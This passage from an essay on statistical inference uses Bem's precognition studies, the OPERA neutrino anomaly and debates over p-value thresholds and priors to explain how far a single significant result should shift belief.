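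Eight of Bem's nine experiments gave significant results. The average effect was d = 0.22, and the combined p-value was about 1 in 100 billion. Anyone who judged the experiments by the usual standards of the field would have had to accept that people can sense the future.

#### The sceptics' reanalysis

In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues replied by giving precognition an illustrative prior probability of 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. Their reasons were that nobody has proposed a mechanism for it, that no organ seems to serve it, and that evolution would have favoured animals that had it. They also pointed out that casinos make money. A player who started with 100 euros, bet 10 at a time and could predict the colour in roulette 53.1% of the time would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million euros before going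 broke.

With that prior, even a perfect experiment with a Bayes factor of 19 would leave the probability of precognition at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Wagenmakers and colleagues also argued that Bem's evidence was weak whatever the prior. Bem had tested several kinds of pictures and found an effect only for the erotic ones. He had also analysed men and women separately without a clear reason. In a book chapter for students, he had advised them to write the article that makes most sense after seeing the results, not the one they had planned. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for ten of his tests, using a standard spread of possible effect sizes. One test favoured precognition by more than 3 to 1, three favoured the null by more than 3 to 1, and the other six gave only weak evidence either way.

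#### Bem's reply

Bem, Utts and Johnson, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, objected to that spread of effect sizes. If precognition existed, the standard prior would give a 57% probability to effects of at least 0.8 in either direction, and 6% to effects above 10. Nobody expects effects that large in such experiments, and if they occurred, their existence would not be in dispute. Bem and colleagues used a narrower bell curve centred on zero, which put 90% of the probability on effects between −0.5 and 0.5. The table compares the two analyses. Bayes factors above 1 favour precognition.

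| Experiment | Participants analysed | Two-sided p | Bayes factor, standard prior | Bayes factor, Bem and colleagues' prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding erotic pictures | 100 | 0.014 | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| 2. Avoiding negative pictures | 150 | 0.018 | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| 3. Reversed priming | 97 | 0.014 | 1.82 | 5.35 |
| 4. Reversed priming, repeated | 99 | 0.028 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| 5. Reversed habituation | 100 | 0.028 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
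| 6. Reversed habituation, repeated | 150 | 0.018 | 1.10 | 3.78 |
| 7. Reversed boredom | 200 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 8. Practice after recall | 100 | 0.058 | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| 9. Practice after recall, repeated | 50 | 0.004 | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| All nine, multiplied | 1,046 | | 0.63 | 13,669 |

The same data give either no evidence or overwhelming evidence for precognition, depending on how large an effect one would expect if it were real. A person who expects only tiny effects finds more support for precognition here, because the observed effects are small. Bem and colleagues are right that the standard prior is unrealistic for this subject. But they based their own prior partly on effect sizes from earlier studies of psychic powers, and if those studies were flawed, the average effect measures the size of the flaw. Wagenmakers (2018), in *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze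 Their Data*, maintains that the original criticism still holds.

Rouder and Morey took a middle position. They warned against multiplying Bayes factors from separate experiments, because several weak results can each favour the null and still point to an effect when pooled. Instead, they pooled the experiments by type of stimulus and left out three whose predicted direction they found unclear. The Bayes factors were between 1.5 and 3.5 for erotic and neutral material, and about 40 for emotional but non-erotic material. They described the 40 as an upper limit because they had not corrected for exploratory analysis or unreported studies. It would move a reader who started at a million to one against precognition to 25,000 to one against it.

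#### A third explanation

All these Bayes factors compare precognition with pure chance. A flaw in the procedure, the analysis or the choice of what to publish could also have produced the results. Suppose a reader gives precognition one chance in a million and such a flaw one chance in a hundred, and thinks either would make Bem's results about equally likely. The flaw then remains 10,000 times as probable as precognition, no matter how many people take part, because each new participant is equally good evidence for both. The same risk of a flaw matters much less for a claim with a prior of 30%, which is 30 times as probable as the flaw. A large sample from one laboratory can therefore settle an expected claim but not a very surprising one.

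Bem wrote that it might be more logical for someone with a low prior to suspect a hidden flaw in a complicated experiment than to believe in psychic powers, so he kept his designs simple. Physicists were similarly doubtful in September 2011, when the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Few believed the result, even though it was about six standard deviations from what relativity allows, and within months the team found a badly connected cable.

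In Bem's case, too, later work pointed to a flaw. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories, and *From Discovery to Justification* quotes the resulting Bayes factor as 5.1 billion in favour of precognition. At face value, that would turn odds of a million to one against into about 5,000 to one in favour. The Transparent Psi Project then repeated the design that had given the largest effect in the pooled data, using a protocol that Bem and other parapsychologists had helped to plan. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* reports that the effect did not appear and that the project's researchers concluded the original finding was probably an artefact. Another attempt in 2025, described in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, gave a Bayes factor of about 40 in favour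 of the null, even with a prior modelled on the one Bem and colleagues had proposed.

### Can a low prior dismiss anything?

Bem and colleagues complained that a sceptic can always choose a prior low enough to defeat any realistic evidence. They calculated that, if one allows only for effects in the predicted direction, a reader would need a prior of 10⁻⁸ or lower to remain about 95% sure of the null after all nine experiments. With a prior of zero, no data could change the reader's mind, and some academics have held that view. Bem cites a 1979 survey of American professors in which 34% of psychologists declared psychic phenomena impossible, compared with 2% of the other respondents.

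Cromwell's rule in statistics is to give a probability of zero only to things that are logically impossible. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

Wagenmakers and colleagues obey the rule, since their prior of 10⁻²⁰ isn't zero. They calculated that if about 2,000 people performed as well as those in Bem's first experiment, the Bayes factor would be around 10²⁴, which would turn their prior into odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of precognition, provided the experiment was entirely confirmatory and done with great care. But the chance of an undetected mistake could never realistically fall as low as 10⁻²⁰, so in practice no experiment would convince someone who held that prior. The prior is also hard to defend as a judgement, because a person would have to be wrong only once in a hundred billion billion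 judgements of that kind. One in a million, the figure in Rouder and Morey's example, is low enough that Bem's data wouldn't overcome it, but a series of careful replications by independent teams still could.

People may also adjust their priors after seeing the data. A reader whose prior was one in a thousand before Bem's paper and one in a billion after it has refused to update. *In Defense of Prior Probability* answers a correspondent who raised this problem by saying that judgement is unavoidable in science, that judgements of plausibility are clearest at the extremes, and that individual biases tend to average out across a community. The last point is weak if the whole community shares a bias. It is safer to fix the prior before looking at the results, or at least to base it on reasons that were available beforehand. Wagenmakers and colleagues chose their prior after reading Bem's paper,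 but part of their argument goes back to a 1955 article by George Price about the lack of any mechanism.

A sceptic needs more evidence to accept precognition than to keep doubting it, and *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results* considers whether this treats the two sides unequally. Under Bayes' rule, the only asymmetry is in the starting odds. A Bayes factor of 10 for precognition and one of 10 against it shift the odds by the same factor in opposite directions, so a reader who updates on both ends up where they began. It becomes unfair if the reader looks for flaws only in studies with unwelcome results.

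### When a claim is evidence for itself

The economist Robin Hanson also challenged Sagan's slogan, in the blog post *Extraordinary Claims Are Extraordinary Evidence*. He argued that people rarely make extraordinary claims without a good reason, so the claim itself is strong evidence that it is true. If a stranger tells you last night's lottery numbers, you are right to believe them, even though the odds against those numbers were millions to one.

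Xu's *Strong Evidence is Common* makes a similar point with numbers. The prior odds that a stranger's name is Mark Xu are about 1 to a million. After he introduces himself, people would probably bet at 20 to 1 that this is the name on his driving licence. His introduction therefore has a Bayes factor of about 20 million. A Wikipedia page that names a country's capital is similarly strong evidence. On this view, people who apply Bayes' rule step by step may get stuck at middling probabilities because they underrate ordinary evidence.

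Both arguments are sound for cases like these, where the claim is one of many equally unlikely alternatives and a person would hardly ever make it if it were false. Such a claim is strong evidence because false reports are rare, but the possibility of a false report limits how strong it can be. A commenter on Xu's post illustrates this limit with forged driving licences. If one person in 1,000 were an identity thief with a perfect forgery, no licence could make you more than 99.9% sure of a name.

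Some journal articles make claims that would be hard to make falsely and easy to expose if false. A paper that describes a new species of beetle and names the museum that holds the specimen should usually convince the reader at once, however unlikely that particular beetle was beforehand. The Higgs boson announcement was similar, since two teams using separate detectors had each found the particle.

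A paper that reports one significant result is different, because the method produces false claims at a known rate. Even in a planned test with a power of 0.8, a significant result has a Bayes factor of only 16, far below 20 million. If ten teams run such a test on the same idea and only a success is published, as in the hot fields Ioannidis described, the Bayes factor falls to about 2.5.

Hanson accepts much of this. In *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, he imagines a person who gets a noisy signal about how bad the next disaster will be and who benefits both from being right and from getting attention. A listener who knows this should scale the claim down for exaggeration, and again because large disasters are rare. In this model neither correction depends on how extreme the claim is, so the listener should shrink a warning of a billion deaths by the same factor as a warning of a million.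 Eliezer Yudkowsky, with whom Hanson was arguing, had emphasised rarity. Hanson thought attention-seeking was the bigger problem in practice, though the model doesn't show this. The model also assumes the speaker always has some real information, whereas researchers who test a false hypothesis many times can get a significant result from pure noise. In a comment to Yudkowsky, Hanson added that academic communities can have "crazy moments", and that extreme published claims deserve more scepticism for that reason.

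Journals can make this worse if they prefer surprising results, because a surprising false positive is then more likely to be printed than a dull one. Replication studies can test whether surprising findings fail more often. Bem's case showed publication bias. Bird reports that the editor of the journal that had published the nine experiments declined to publish replications that found nothing, following a policy against printing any replications. The same journal did later publish a set of failed replications, in 2012, according to FORRT's *Feeling the future*, a record of attempts to repeat the work. It lists eight replications, of which seven failed and one had mixed results.

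## How far one result should move a sceptical reader

Suppose a reader thinks a new claim has a 10% chance of being true before seeing a study's result, then learns that the study found a significant effect. How much more likely the claim becomes depends on whether the reader knows the exact p-value or only that it was below 0.05.

### "Below 0.05" and "exactly 0.05"

The Bayes factor of 16 for a significant result, at a power of 0.8 and an alpha of 0.05, applies only if the reader knows just that the result was significant. Papers usually report the p-value, and a p-value just under the threshold is much weaker evidence than that.

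The field that tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, gets 80 true positives and 45 false ones. About 31 of the true positives and one of the false ones will have a p-value below 0.001. About 3 true positives and 9 false ones will have a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05, so a finding in that range has a 23% chance of being true, compared with 64% for all significant findings.

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, show why a p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence for an effect. When there is no effect, all p-values are equally likely, so 1% of them fall between 0.04 and 0.05. When there is an effect, p-values concentrate near zero, and at most 3.7% fall in that range, which happens when the study's power is about one half. With a power of 98%, only about 0.5% do, so a p-value of 0.045 from such a study is evidence against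 the effect. Senn (2014), in *P Values*, likewise argues that more power makes the bare statement "it was significant" more convincing but eventually makes a particular p-value such as 0.047 less convincing.

Sellke and colleagues simulate tests of a long series of drugs, half of which have practically no effect. Among the drugs with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23% are ineffective, whatever one assumes about the effective drugs, and the figure is typically close to 50%.

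*Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) analyses a trial in Thailand that tested a combination of two HIV vaccines on about 16,400 people. In the vaccine group 51 people became infected, compared with 74 in the placebo group (one-sided p = 0.02). The trial had a power of 0.45 and a one-sided alpha of 0.05, so knowing only that the result was significant gives a Bayes factor of 9. The actual data give a Bayes factor of about 4 with the effect sizes that the trial's planners considered plausible, and no assumption about the effect size could raise it above 8.35.

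### The most that a p-value can show

The Bayes factor depends on how large one expects real effects to be, and readers disagree about that. Sellke and colleagues therefore worked out an upper limit that requires only the p-value. Under fairly general conditions, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is at most

1 / (−e × p × ln p)

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.05, ln p is about −3.0, so the denominator is 0.41 and the limit is 2.5.

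The derivation treats the p-value as the data. If there is no effect, the p-value has a flat distribution with a height of 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. Sellke and colleagues represent real effects by the family of curves ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller ξ puts more p-values near zero. The Bayes factor for each curve is its height at the observed p-value. This height is greatest when ξ = −1/ln p, and substituting that value gives the formula. Someone who is unsure about ξ must average over several curves, and an average can't exceed the maximum.

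The table shows this limit and the highest posterior a reader with a 10% prior can reach. The last two columns place no restrictions on what effects the reader expects.

| p-value | Largest Bayes factor, by the formula | Posterior from a 10% prior | Largest Bayes factor for any expected effect | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 21% | 6.8 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 47% | 28 | 75% |
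| 0.005 | 13.9 | 61% | 51 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 86% | 225 | 96% |

Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage introduced such a limit in 1963. As *A nomogram for P values* explains, they found the largest possible Bayes factor by supposing that the alternative hypothesis predicted exactly the effect the study observed. The right-hand columns use this method. Hardly anyone holds such a belief in advance, so Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, considered only priors that treat both directions alike and make larger effects no more likely than smaller ones. If the null hypothesis starts at 50%, a p-value of 0.05 then leaves it with a probability of at least about 30%. The 2001 formula gives 29% and doesn't require specifying effect sizes.

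The limit relies on several assumptions. The null hypothesis must be precise, meaning that the effect is zero or too close to zero for the study to tell the difference. The p-value must be below about 0.37 and must be valid, so the formula doesn't apply if researchers tried several analyses and reported the best. Real effects must also push p-values towards zero in a regular way, which roughly means that the chance that a p-value below some cut-off is also below half that cut-off must increase as the cut-off shrinks. This holds for common two-sided tests if the reader's expectations are centred on zero. A reader whose theory predicts a particular effect size can get stronger evidence from the same data, up to the limits in the right-hand columns. This gives claims that come from a well-tested theory another advantage.

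The *Thinker* experiment had p = 0.03, for which the formula gives a limit of 3.5, so the Bayes factor of 3 that raised a 10% prior to 25% was close to the most favourable reading of the data. Bem and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for the nine precognition experiments using a prior designed to be fair to small effects, and each one is below the limit for that experiment's p-value.

In a small study, the real Bayes factor can be far below the limit. Bayarri and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Asian-American students answered questions about their family background, to make them think of their Asian identity, and then chose between a sum of money now and a larger sum later. The 37 students in this group were more patient than the 34 in a control group, with p = 0.001, for which the limit is 53. But if the effect was as small as similar effects usually are, the study had a power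 of only 0.19, and Bayarri and colleagues think 53 is probably far too high. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a guide for researchers, likewise recommends the formula as the largest Bayes factor one could reasonably defend.

Many people still read p = 0.05 as a 5% chance that the null hypothesis is true. By the same formula, this would be correct only if the null hypothesis had a probability of 11% or less before the study, which means the effect was already almost 90% likely. Anyone who treats p = 0.05 as near-proof is making a similar assumption without stating it, and Berger and Sellke ask who would be convinced by a researcher who stated it openly.

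### The proposal for a threshold of 0.005

Bayarri and colleagues noted that the upper limit on the Bayes factor for a p-value of 0.005 is close to 16, the value that researchers implicitly accept when they plan for a power of 0.8 and an alpha of 0.05. They suggested that research communities might want to make 0.005 the standard threshold. In *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018), Daniel Benjamin, James Berger and 70 others formally proposed this threshold for claims of new discoveries and suggested calling results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive".

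In the field with 1,000 hypotheses, an alpha of 0.005 cuts false positives from 45 to about 4 or 5. If researchers keep power at 0.8, the PPV rises from 64% to 95%, but they need about 70% more participants. If they can't recruit more, power falls to about 0.5 and they miss half the real effects instead of a fifth, though the PPV would still be 92%.

Daniël Lakens and 87 others replied the same year in *Justify Your Alpha*. They doubted there was good evidence that a lower threshold would make research more replicable, and worried that larger samples would leave less money for replications. They wanted researchers to choose an alpha for each study before collecting the data, explain the choice, and stop using the label "statistically significant".

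Bayarri and colleagues describe how the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a large British genetics project, set its significance threshold in 2007. The consortium put the prior odds that any one genetic variant was linked to a disease at 1 to 100,000, assumed a power of 0.5, and wanted odds of 10 to 1 that a reported link was real. This required an alpha of 0.0000005. The consortium reported 21 links, and virtually all of them have replicated.

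The arithmetic partly supports both sides. No single alpha suits both a claim with a prior of 50% and one with a prior of 1 in 100,000, so a justified alpha is better when researchers choose it honestly. But researchers who want to publish have a reason to justify a lenient one, and a common default protects readers from that. The dispute matters less to readers, who can use the exact p-value. A p-value just below 0.005 raises the probability of a claim from 10% to at most 61%, so even under the stricter rule the weakest "discoveries" would be only a little more likely true than false.

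### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The same p-value can mean different things in small and large samples. Harold Jeffreys noticed this in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley published a well-known paper about it in 1957. If the sample grows while the p-value stays at 0.05, the probability that the null hypothesis is true rises towards 100%.

Berger and Sellke consider a reader who puts 50% on an effect of exactly zero and spreads the other 50% over a bell curve as wide as the differences between individuals. After a p-value of 0.05, this reader should put the probability of no effect at 52% if the study had 50 people and 82% if it had 1,000. The Bayes factor in the larger study is 4.6 in favour of no effect, so a reader who initially gave the effect a 10% chance should lower that to about 2% after seeing this significant result.

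With 1,000 people, a p-value of 0.05 means that the estimated effect is only 0.06 standard deviations. That would be a little surprising if the null hypothesis were true, since an estimate at least that large would occur one time in twenty. It would be much more surprising if the alternative were true and the effect were perhaps half a standard deviation or a whole one, since an effect of that size would have given an extremely small p-value.

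The conclusion depends on how large an effect the reader expected, as the statistician Stephen Senn stresses in *Two cheers for P-values?* (2001). If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1, the same data favour an effect by about 2 to 1. Two people can give the null hypothesis the same prior, see the same data and reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how large the effect would be if it existed. The paradox is therefore a reason to state which effect sizes a claim implies, not to dismiss every small effect found in a large sample. The formula 1 / (−e × p × ln p) hides the problem because, as *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) points out, limits of this kind can never show evidence in favour of the null.

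### Is the p-value to blame, or the lump on zero?

Some statisticians think these comparisons are unfair to the p-value. Casella and Berger (1987) replied to Berger and Sellke in the same journal issue with *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*. (This is Roger Berger, not Sellke's co-author James Berger.) They argue that few experimenters want to show merely that "there is a difference"; most want to show that a new treatment is better, so the hypothesis to reject is that the effect is zero *or negative*.

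Casella and Berger consider how to test whether an effect is positive, against the hypothesis that it is zero or negative. Among priors that spread belief smoothly and evenly on both sides of zero, with no lump at zero, the lowest probability that can remain for "zero or negative" is exactly the one-sided p-value. They also show that if a reader assigns 50% to "zero or negative", putting all of that 50% on exactly zero favours that hypothesis most. They therefore doubt that a prior with half its weight on a single point is impartial, even though it splits belief equally between the two hypotheses. James Berger later agreed that the conflict between p-values and Bayesian probabilities arises mainly with precise null hypotheses.

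*The pathetic P-value* (Senn, 2015) describes how, in 1908, the statistician who published as "Student" compared two sleep-inducing drugs and calculated odds of 666 to 1 that one was better. He got these odds from what we would now call a one-sided p-value of 0.0015, using a method that goes back to Laplace and assumes a smooth prior. Ronald Fisher later used p-values more modestly, claiming only that the result was significant. Jeffreys then introduced the lump because he wanted scientists to be able to confirm simple laws, as in the argument about the crows. Senn concludes that the quarrel is between two kinds of Bayesian, and that critics reject the p-value because it "disagrees with a procedure that disagrees with itself".

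The pharmacologist David Colquhoun answered Senn in the comments. He said that he does want to rule out the possibility that a drug and a placebo are identical before he estimates how well the drug works, and that most experimenters behave as if they were testing this. He calculates that anyone who claims a discovery based on p = 0.047 will be wrong at least 30% of the time, unless the effect was more likely than not to be real before the experiment. Senn replied that this number depends heavily on Colquhoun's assumptions.

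Casella, Berger and Senn are right about where the gap comes from, but even without the lump, a p-value can't safely be read as a probability. The match holds in the limit of an extremely wide prior, which treats huge effects as no less likely than small ones. In the *Thinker* experiment, the one-sided p-value was 0.015, so a reader with such a prior would be 98.5% sure that the pictures lower belief. The sceptic with the narrow curve around zero also has no lump, but is only about 90% sure and expects the effect to be a third of the published size.

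The lump of prior probability on zero effect suits precognition, where "nothing happens" is a serious possibility, better than it suits a comparison of two active drugs. Berger and Sellke don't need the effect to be *exactly* zero, since the lump can stand for a narrow range around it. Sellke and colleagues say this approximation works if the range extends less than a quarter of the study's standard error (the typical random error in its estimate) on each side of zero. In a study of 1,000 people that is less than 0.01 standard deviations, and in very large studies the range covers little more than zero itself.

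### The ceiling set by undetected error

All these calculations assume that the p-value is correct, but some studies go wrong in ways that nobody notices. Ioannidis's bias term, *u*, which stands for negative results that researchers turn into positive ones, puts a ceiling on what a field can achieve. Even with a power of 1 and an alpha of 0, his formula reduces to

PPV = R / (R + u)

If one hypothesis in ten is true and bias causes 10% of results that should have been negative to be reported as positive (*u* = 0.10), the probability that a positive finding is true (the PPV) can't exceed 53%, however large the studies are and however strict the significance threshold.

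The chance of error limits how much a single result can support a claim. If the effect isn't real, the probability of the result is at least the probability that an error would produce it. The Bayes factor is therefore at most 1 divided by the probability of such an error. If there is a 5% chance that a mistake in the procedure or analysis would produce the finding, the Bayes factor can't exceed 20, and a claim with a 10% prior can't rise above 69%, even if the p-value is one in a billion.

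In 2011, for example, the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. These very light particles, which pass through rock, appeared to cover the 730 kilometres from CERN near Geneva to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The analysis used some 16,000 neutrinos recorded over three years, and chance alone would produce a discrepancy of that size about once in a billion tries.

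Physicists had strong reasons to doubt OPERA's result. Besides the evidence for relativity, neutrinos from an exploding star had reached Earth in 1987 within hours of its light, after travelling for about 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early, although those neutrinos had much less energy. If a physicist gave the claim a prior probability of one in a million and put the chance of a hidden timing error producing such a result at one in 1,000, the Bayes factor would be at most 1,000, however small the p-value. The claim would still have only about one chance in 1,000 of being true.

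In November 2011 the OPERA team repeated its measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which again seemed to arrive sooner than light would have. This ruled out one suspected error, in matching the neutrinos to the pulses that produced them, but the test used the same clocks and cables. Early in 2012 the team found a bad connection in a fibre-optic cable that carried the time signal, which had made the neutrinos appear early. ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, then measured a speed consistent with that of light, and so did OPERA once the team had fixed the fault.

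The OPERA case shows that when a claim is very improbable, checking the equipment or building different equipment is far more useful than collecting more data. The case isn't evidence of carelessness, because OPERA's scientists published their result as an anomaly and asked others to look for the mistake.

### What a second study adds

A second study can get past the ceiling if its errors are independent of the first study's. Each significant result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16, so odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9 (64%) after the first study and 256 to 9 (97%) after a successful repeat.

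Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extend Ioannidis's formula to any number of studies. If B(x, r, n) is the probability of getting at least *r* significant results in *n* studies that each have a probability *x* of significance, then

PPV = R × B(power, r, n) / [R × B(power, r, n) + B(alpha, r, n)]

Of 166 links between genes and diseases that researchers had studied at least three times, only 6 replicated consistently. Suppose ten teams test a hypothesis with prior odds of 1 to 10 and a power of 0.8. If at least one team gets a statistically significant result, the hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true. If at least three do, the chance is 90%. With a power of 0.2, at least three significant results give a chance of only 74%.

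The formula assumes that the reader hears about every study, including the failures. With a power of 0.8, a real effect fails to reach significance 20% of the time and a false one 95% of the time, so a failure divides the odds that the effect is real by almost 5. One success and one failure raise a 10% prior to 27%, so a reader who calls the evidence mixed and settles on 50% is too generous.

Bias also weakens the evidence from repetition. If *u* is 0.10 in both studies, two successes raise a 10% prior to 78%, compared with 97% without bias. If the first study has that bias but the second follows a plan published in advance and has none, they raise it to 91%. Moonesinghe and colleagues say that repetition must go with full reporting, and that several small studies with low power remain weak evidence even when they agree.

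Two successes can look less impressive once the reader knows the exact p-values. If two equally large studies both find an effect in the same direction with p = 0.05, pooling their data gives a p-value of about 0.0056. The Bayes factor is then at most about 13, which raises a 10% prior to no more than 59%. Held's threshold for believing an unprecedented claim is also 0.0056, so in effect he asks one study to supply as much evidence as two that only just reach significance.

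### Working backwards to the prior

People who disagree about priors can also work backwards, as Matthews and Held do, by calculating which prior would leave a finding unconvincing and then arguing about whether that prior is reasonable. I. J. Good suggested this method in 1950, but few people used it until Matthews took it up.

For a significant difference with a 95% confidence interval from L to U, both above zero, Matthews's sceptical curve has 95% of its probability between −SL and +SL, where

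SL = (U − L)² / (4 × √(U × L))

For the *Thinker* experiment, the interval runs from about 0.07 to 1.13, which gives what Matthews calls a scepticism limit (SL) of about 1.

For ratios, the same formula applies to their logarithms. In the Thai HIV trial, vaccinated people had 0.69 times the infection risk of the placebo group, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.98. The sceptical range then runs from about a third of the placebo group's risk to three times that risk. So a sceptic who thought the vaccine might cut infections by almost two-thirds could still conclude that the trial had not ruled out "no effect". Few people would have expected a larger benefit, since neither component had worked alone. A later trial in South Africa tested an adapted version of the combination and stopped in 2020 after finding no protection.

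*Beyond ‘significance’* (Matthews, 2018) shows that, for claims without precedent, the test of intrinsic credibility amounts to requiring a p-value of 0.013 or less. This is more lenient than Held's threshold of 0.0056, and Matthews warns that a finding that fails the test may still gain support later.

Pawel and Held (2021), in *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success*, use the method to judge replications. They find the sceptical curve that reduces the original study's Bayes factor to a chosen level, such as 10. They then compare this sceptic with an advocate who takes the original result at face value, and call the replication a success if its data favour the advocate by at least that level. In their example, the original estimate is 3 standard errors from zero, and the estimate from a replication of the same size is 2.5 standard errors away. At a level of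 10 the replication fails, because it favours the advocate by only 3.5 to 1. At a level of 3 it succeeds, with 7.4 to 1. Both studies are significant under the usual rule, so this test is stricter.

One drawback is that the sceptic and the advocate both spread their belief over a range of possible effects, with no special weight on zero. Consonni and Egidi (2024), in *Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors*, prove that no replication, however large, can then settle their disagreement completely. In Pawel and Held's example at a level of 10, an infinitely large replication that matched the original estimate exactly would favour the advocate by only about 21 to 1. Consonni and Egidi propose bringing back a lump of probability on zero for the sceptic, because a sceptic who only expects small effects never quite claims that there is no effect.

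## The objection that effects are rarely exactly zero

The calculations with 1,000 hypotheses divide them into those with an effect and those with none. Paul Meehl and Jacob Cohen thought the second group was almost empty. If they were right, "false positive" needs another definition.

### Why the null might always be false

Meehl argued in 1967 that any stimulus a person can notice probably has some effect, however tiny, on whatever performance a psychologist measures. Cohen wrote in 1990 that the null hypothesis, taken literally, is "always false in the real world". The statistician John Tukey wrote a year later that the effects of any two treatments always differ at some decimal place.

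The claim is easiest to believe about observational data. Meehl and David Lykken compared 15 characteristics of 57,000 Minnesota high school students, such as their father's occupation, their number of siblings and whether they liked school. All 105 pairings showed a statistically significant association. People who differ in one way tend to differ in many others, so almost any two characteristics will show a significant association in a large enough sample.

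On this view, whether a result is statistically significant depends partly on how many people took part. A difference of 0.02 standard deviations is too small to matter for most purposes, but a study of about 80,000 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Meehl also pointed out that if every difference is real, a very large study will always detect it, and a false theory that predicts its direction will be right about half the time. A true theory would be right nearly every time, so a successful prediction has a Bayes factor of only about 2, which would raise a theory's probability from 10% to 18%. Therefore, even if the null is always false, a significant difference in the predicted direction is only weak evidence for a paper's explanation.

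### Drawing effects from a continuous range

Wilson, Harris and Wixted (2020) based a model of research on this objection in *Science is not a signal detection problem*. True effects in research come in all sizes, and Wilson and colleagues think an effect of exactly zero can be ruled out before anyone collects data. In a hearing test, by contrast, the experimenter knows whether there was a tone on each trial, so each answer is either right or wrong.

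They assumed that effect sizes follow an exponential curve, which is highest at zero and falls steadily, so that small effects are common and large ones rare. They chose this curve because it adds the least information beyond the average effect and the fact that effects are never negative, since they define the true direction as positive. They simulated experiments by drawing an effect and a sample size at random, and adjusted the averages until the significant results resembled the original findings in a large replication project in psychology. This gave an average true effect of 0.53 standard deviations for cognitive psychology and 0.22 for social psychology.

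In the social psychology simulation, 22% of experiments reached significance. The significant experiments had an average true effect of 0.43, about twice the average for all experiments, and only about 3.5% of them pointed in the wrong direction. Wilson and colleagues conclude that most significant findings in psychology are "true", meaning that the effect is above zero and in the reported direction.

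They note that the usual two-group model gives nearly the same share of significant results. If one hypothesis in five is true, power is 0.8 and alpha is 0.05, then 20% of experiments give significant results, and a fifth of those are false positives. Two models can therefore give nearly the same rate of significant results but different shares of false ones among them, 20% in this model and 3.5% in the other.

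Much of that gap comes from the definition of "true". If effect sizes follow an exponential curve with an average of 0.22 standard deviations, only about 10% are above 0.5 and about 37% are below 0.1. Two people could describe this same field and disagree about whether 10% or all of its hypotheses are true, because one counts only effects above half a standard deviation and the other counts any effect that isn't exactly zero.

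The model assumes that no effect is exactly zero, so it can't be evidence for that claim. Wilson and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that doesn't rely on the model. Among 60 replications that failed to reach significance, the average effect was still clearly above zero (p = 0.001), so the original findings can't all have been false positives. But a minority of real effects could have raised the average on their own, so the other findings may still have been false positives.

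Wilson and colleagues also identify a drawback of larger samples. If effects fall into two groups, real and zero, larger studies detect more real effects and no more false ones. If effects vary continuously, larger studies also detect effects too small to matter. With the social psychology curve, the average true effect behind significant results peaks at 0.46 when studies have 13 participants, and falls towards 0.22 as studies grow. Wilson and colleagues therefore see ordinary research as inexpensive screening, and recommend large replications of the findings that attract attention. This suits a field that can afford those replications. It serves readers badly if they have only the original paper, because in the 13-person case the average published effect would be 0.85, nearly double the true one.

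### Ioannidis's model without the two groups

If no effect is exactly zero, calculating the PPV requires another way to separate true hypotheses from false ones. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, adapted Ioannidis's model by counting a hypothesis as true only if the effect is larger than 0.5 standard deviations in either direction. A significant result counts as a true positive only if the effect is that large and the study gets its direction right.

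In the simulation by Neves and colleagues, each scientist draws an effect from some distribution and compares two groups, with a sample large enough to give the chosen power for a typical true effect. Significant results are published. After a non-significant result, the scientist either repeats the experiment until a result is significant and publishes that, with a probability equal to Ioannidis's bias term *u*, or leaves the result unpublished. The simulation keeps Ioannidis's priors, power and bias, and changes only the shape of the distribution. The table gives the PPV for most of his types of study under two of the shapes. One is a single bell curve around zero, and the other mixes a very narrow bell curve with a wide one, so that most effects are tiny and a few are large.

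| Type of study | Ioannidis's formula | Narrow and wide curves | Single curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good randomised trial | 85% | 79% | 76% |
| Meta-analysis of small, inconclusive studies | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| Small early-phase trial, well run | 23% | 25% | 22% |
| Small early-phase trial, badly run | 17% | 18% | 16% |
| Exploratory epidemiology, adequate power | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Exploratory epidemiology, low power | 12% | 14% | 12% |

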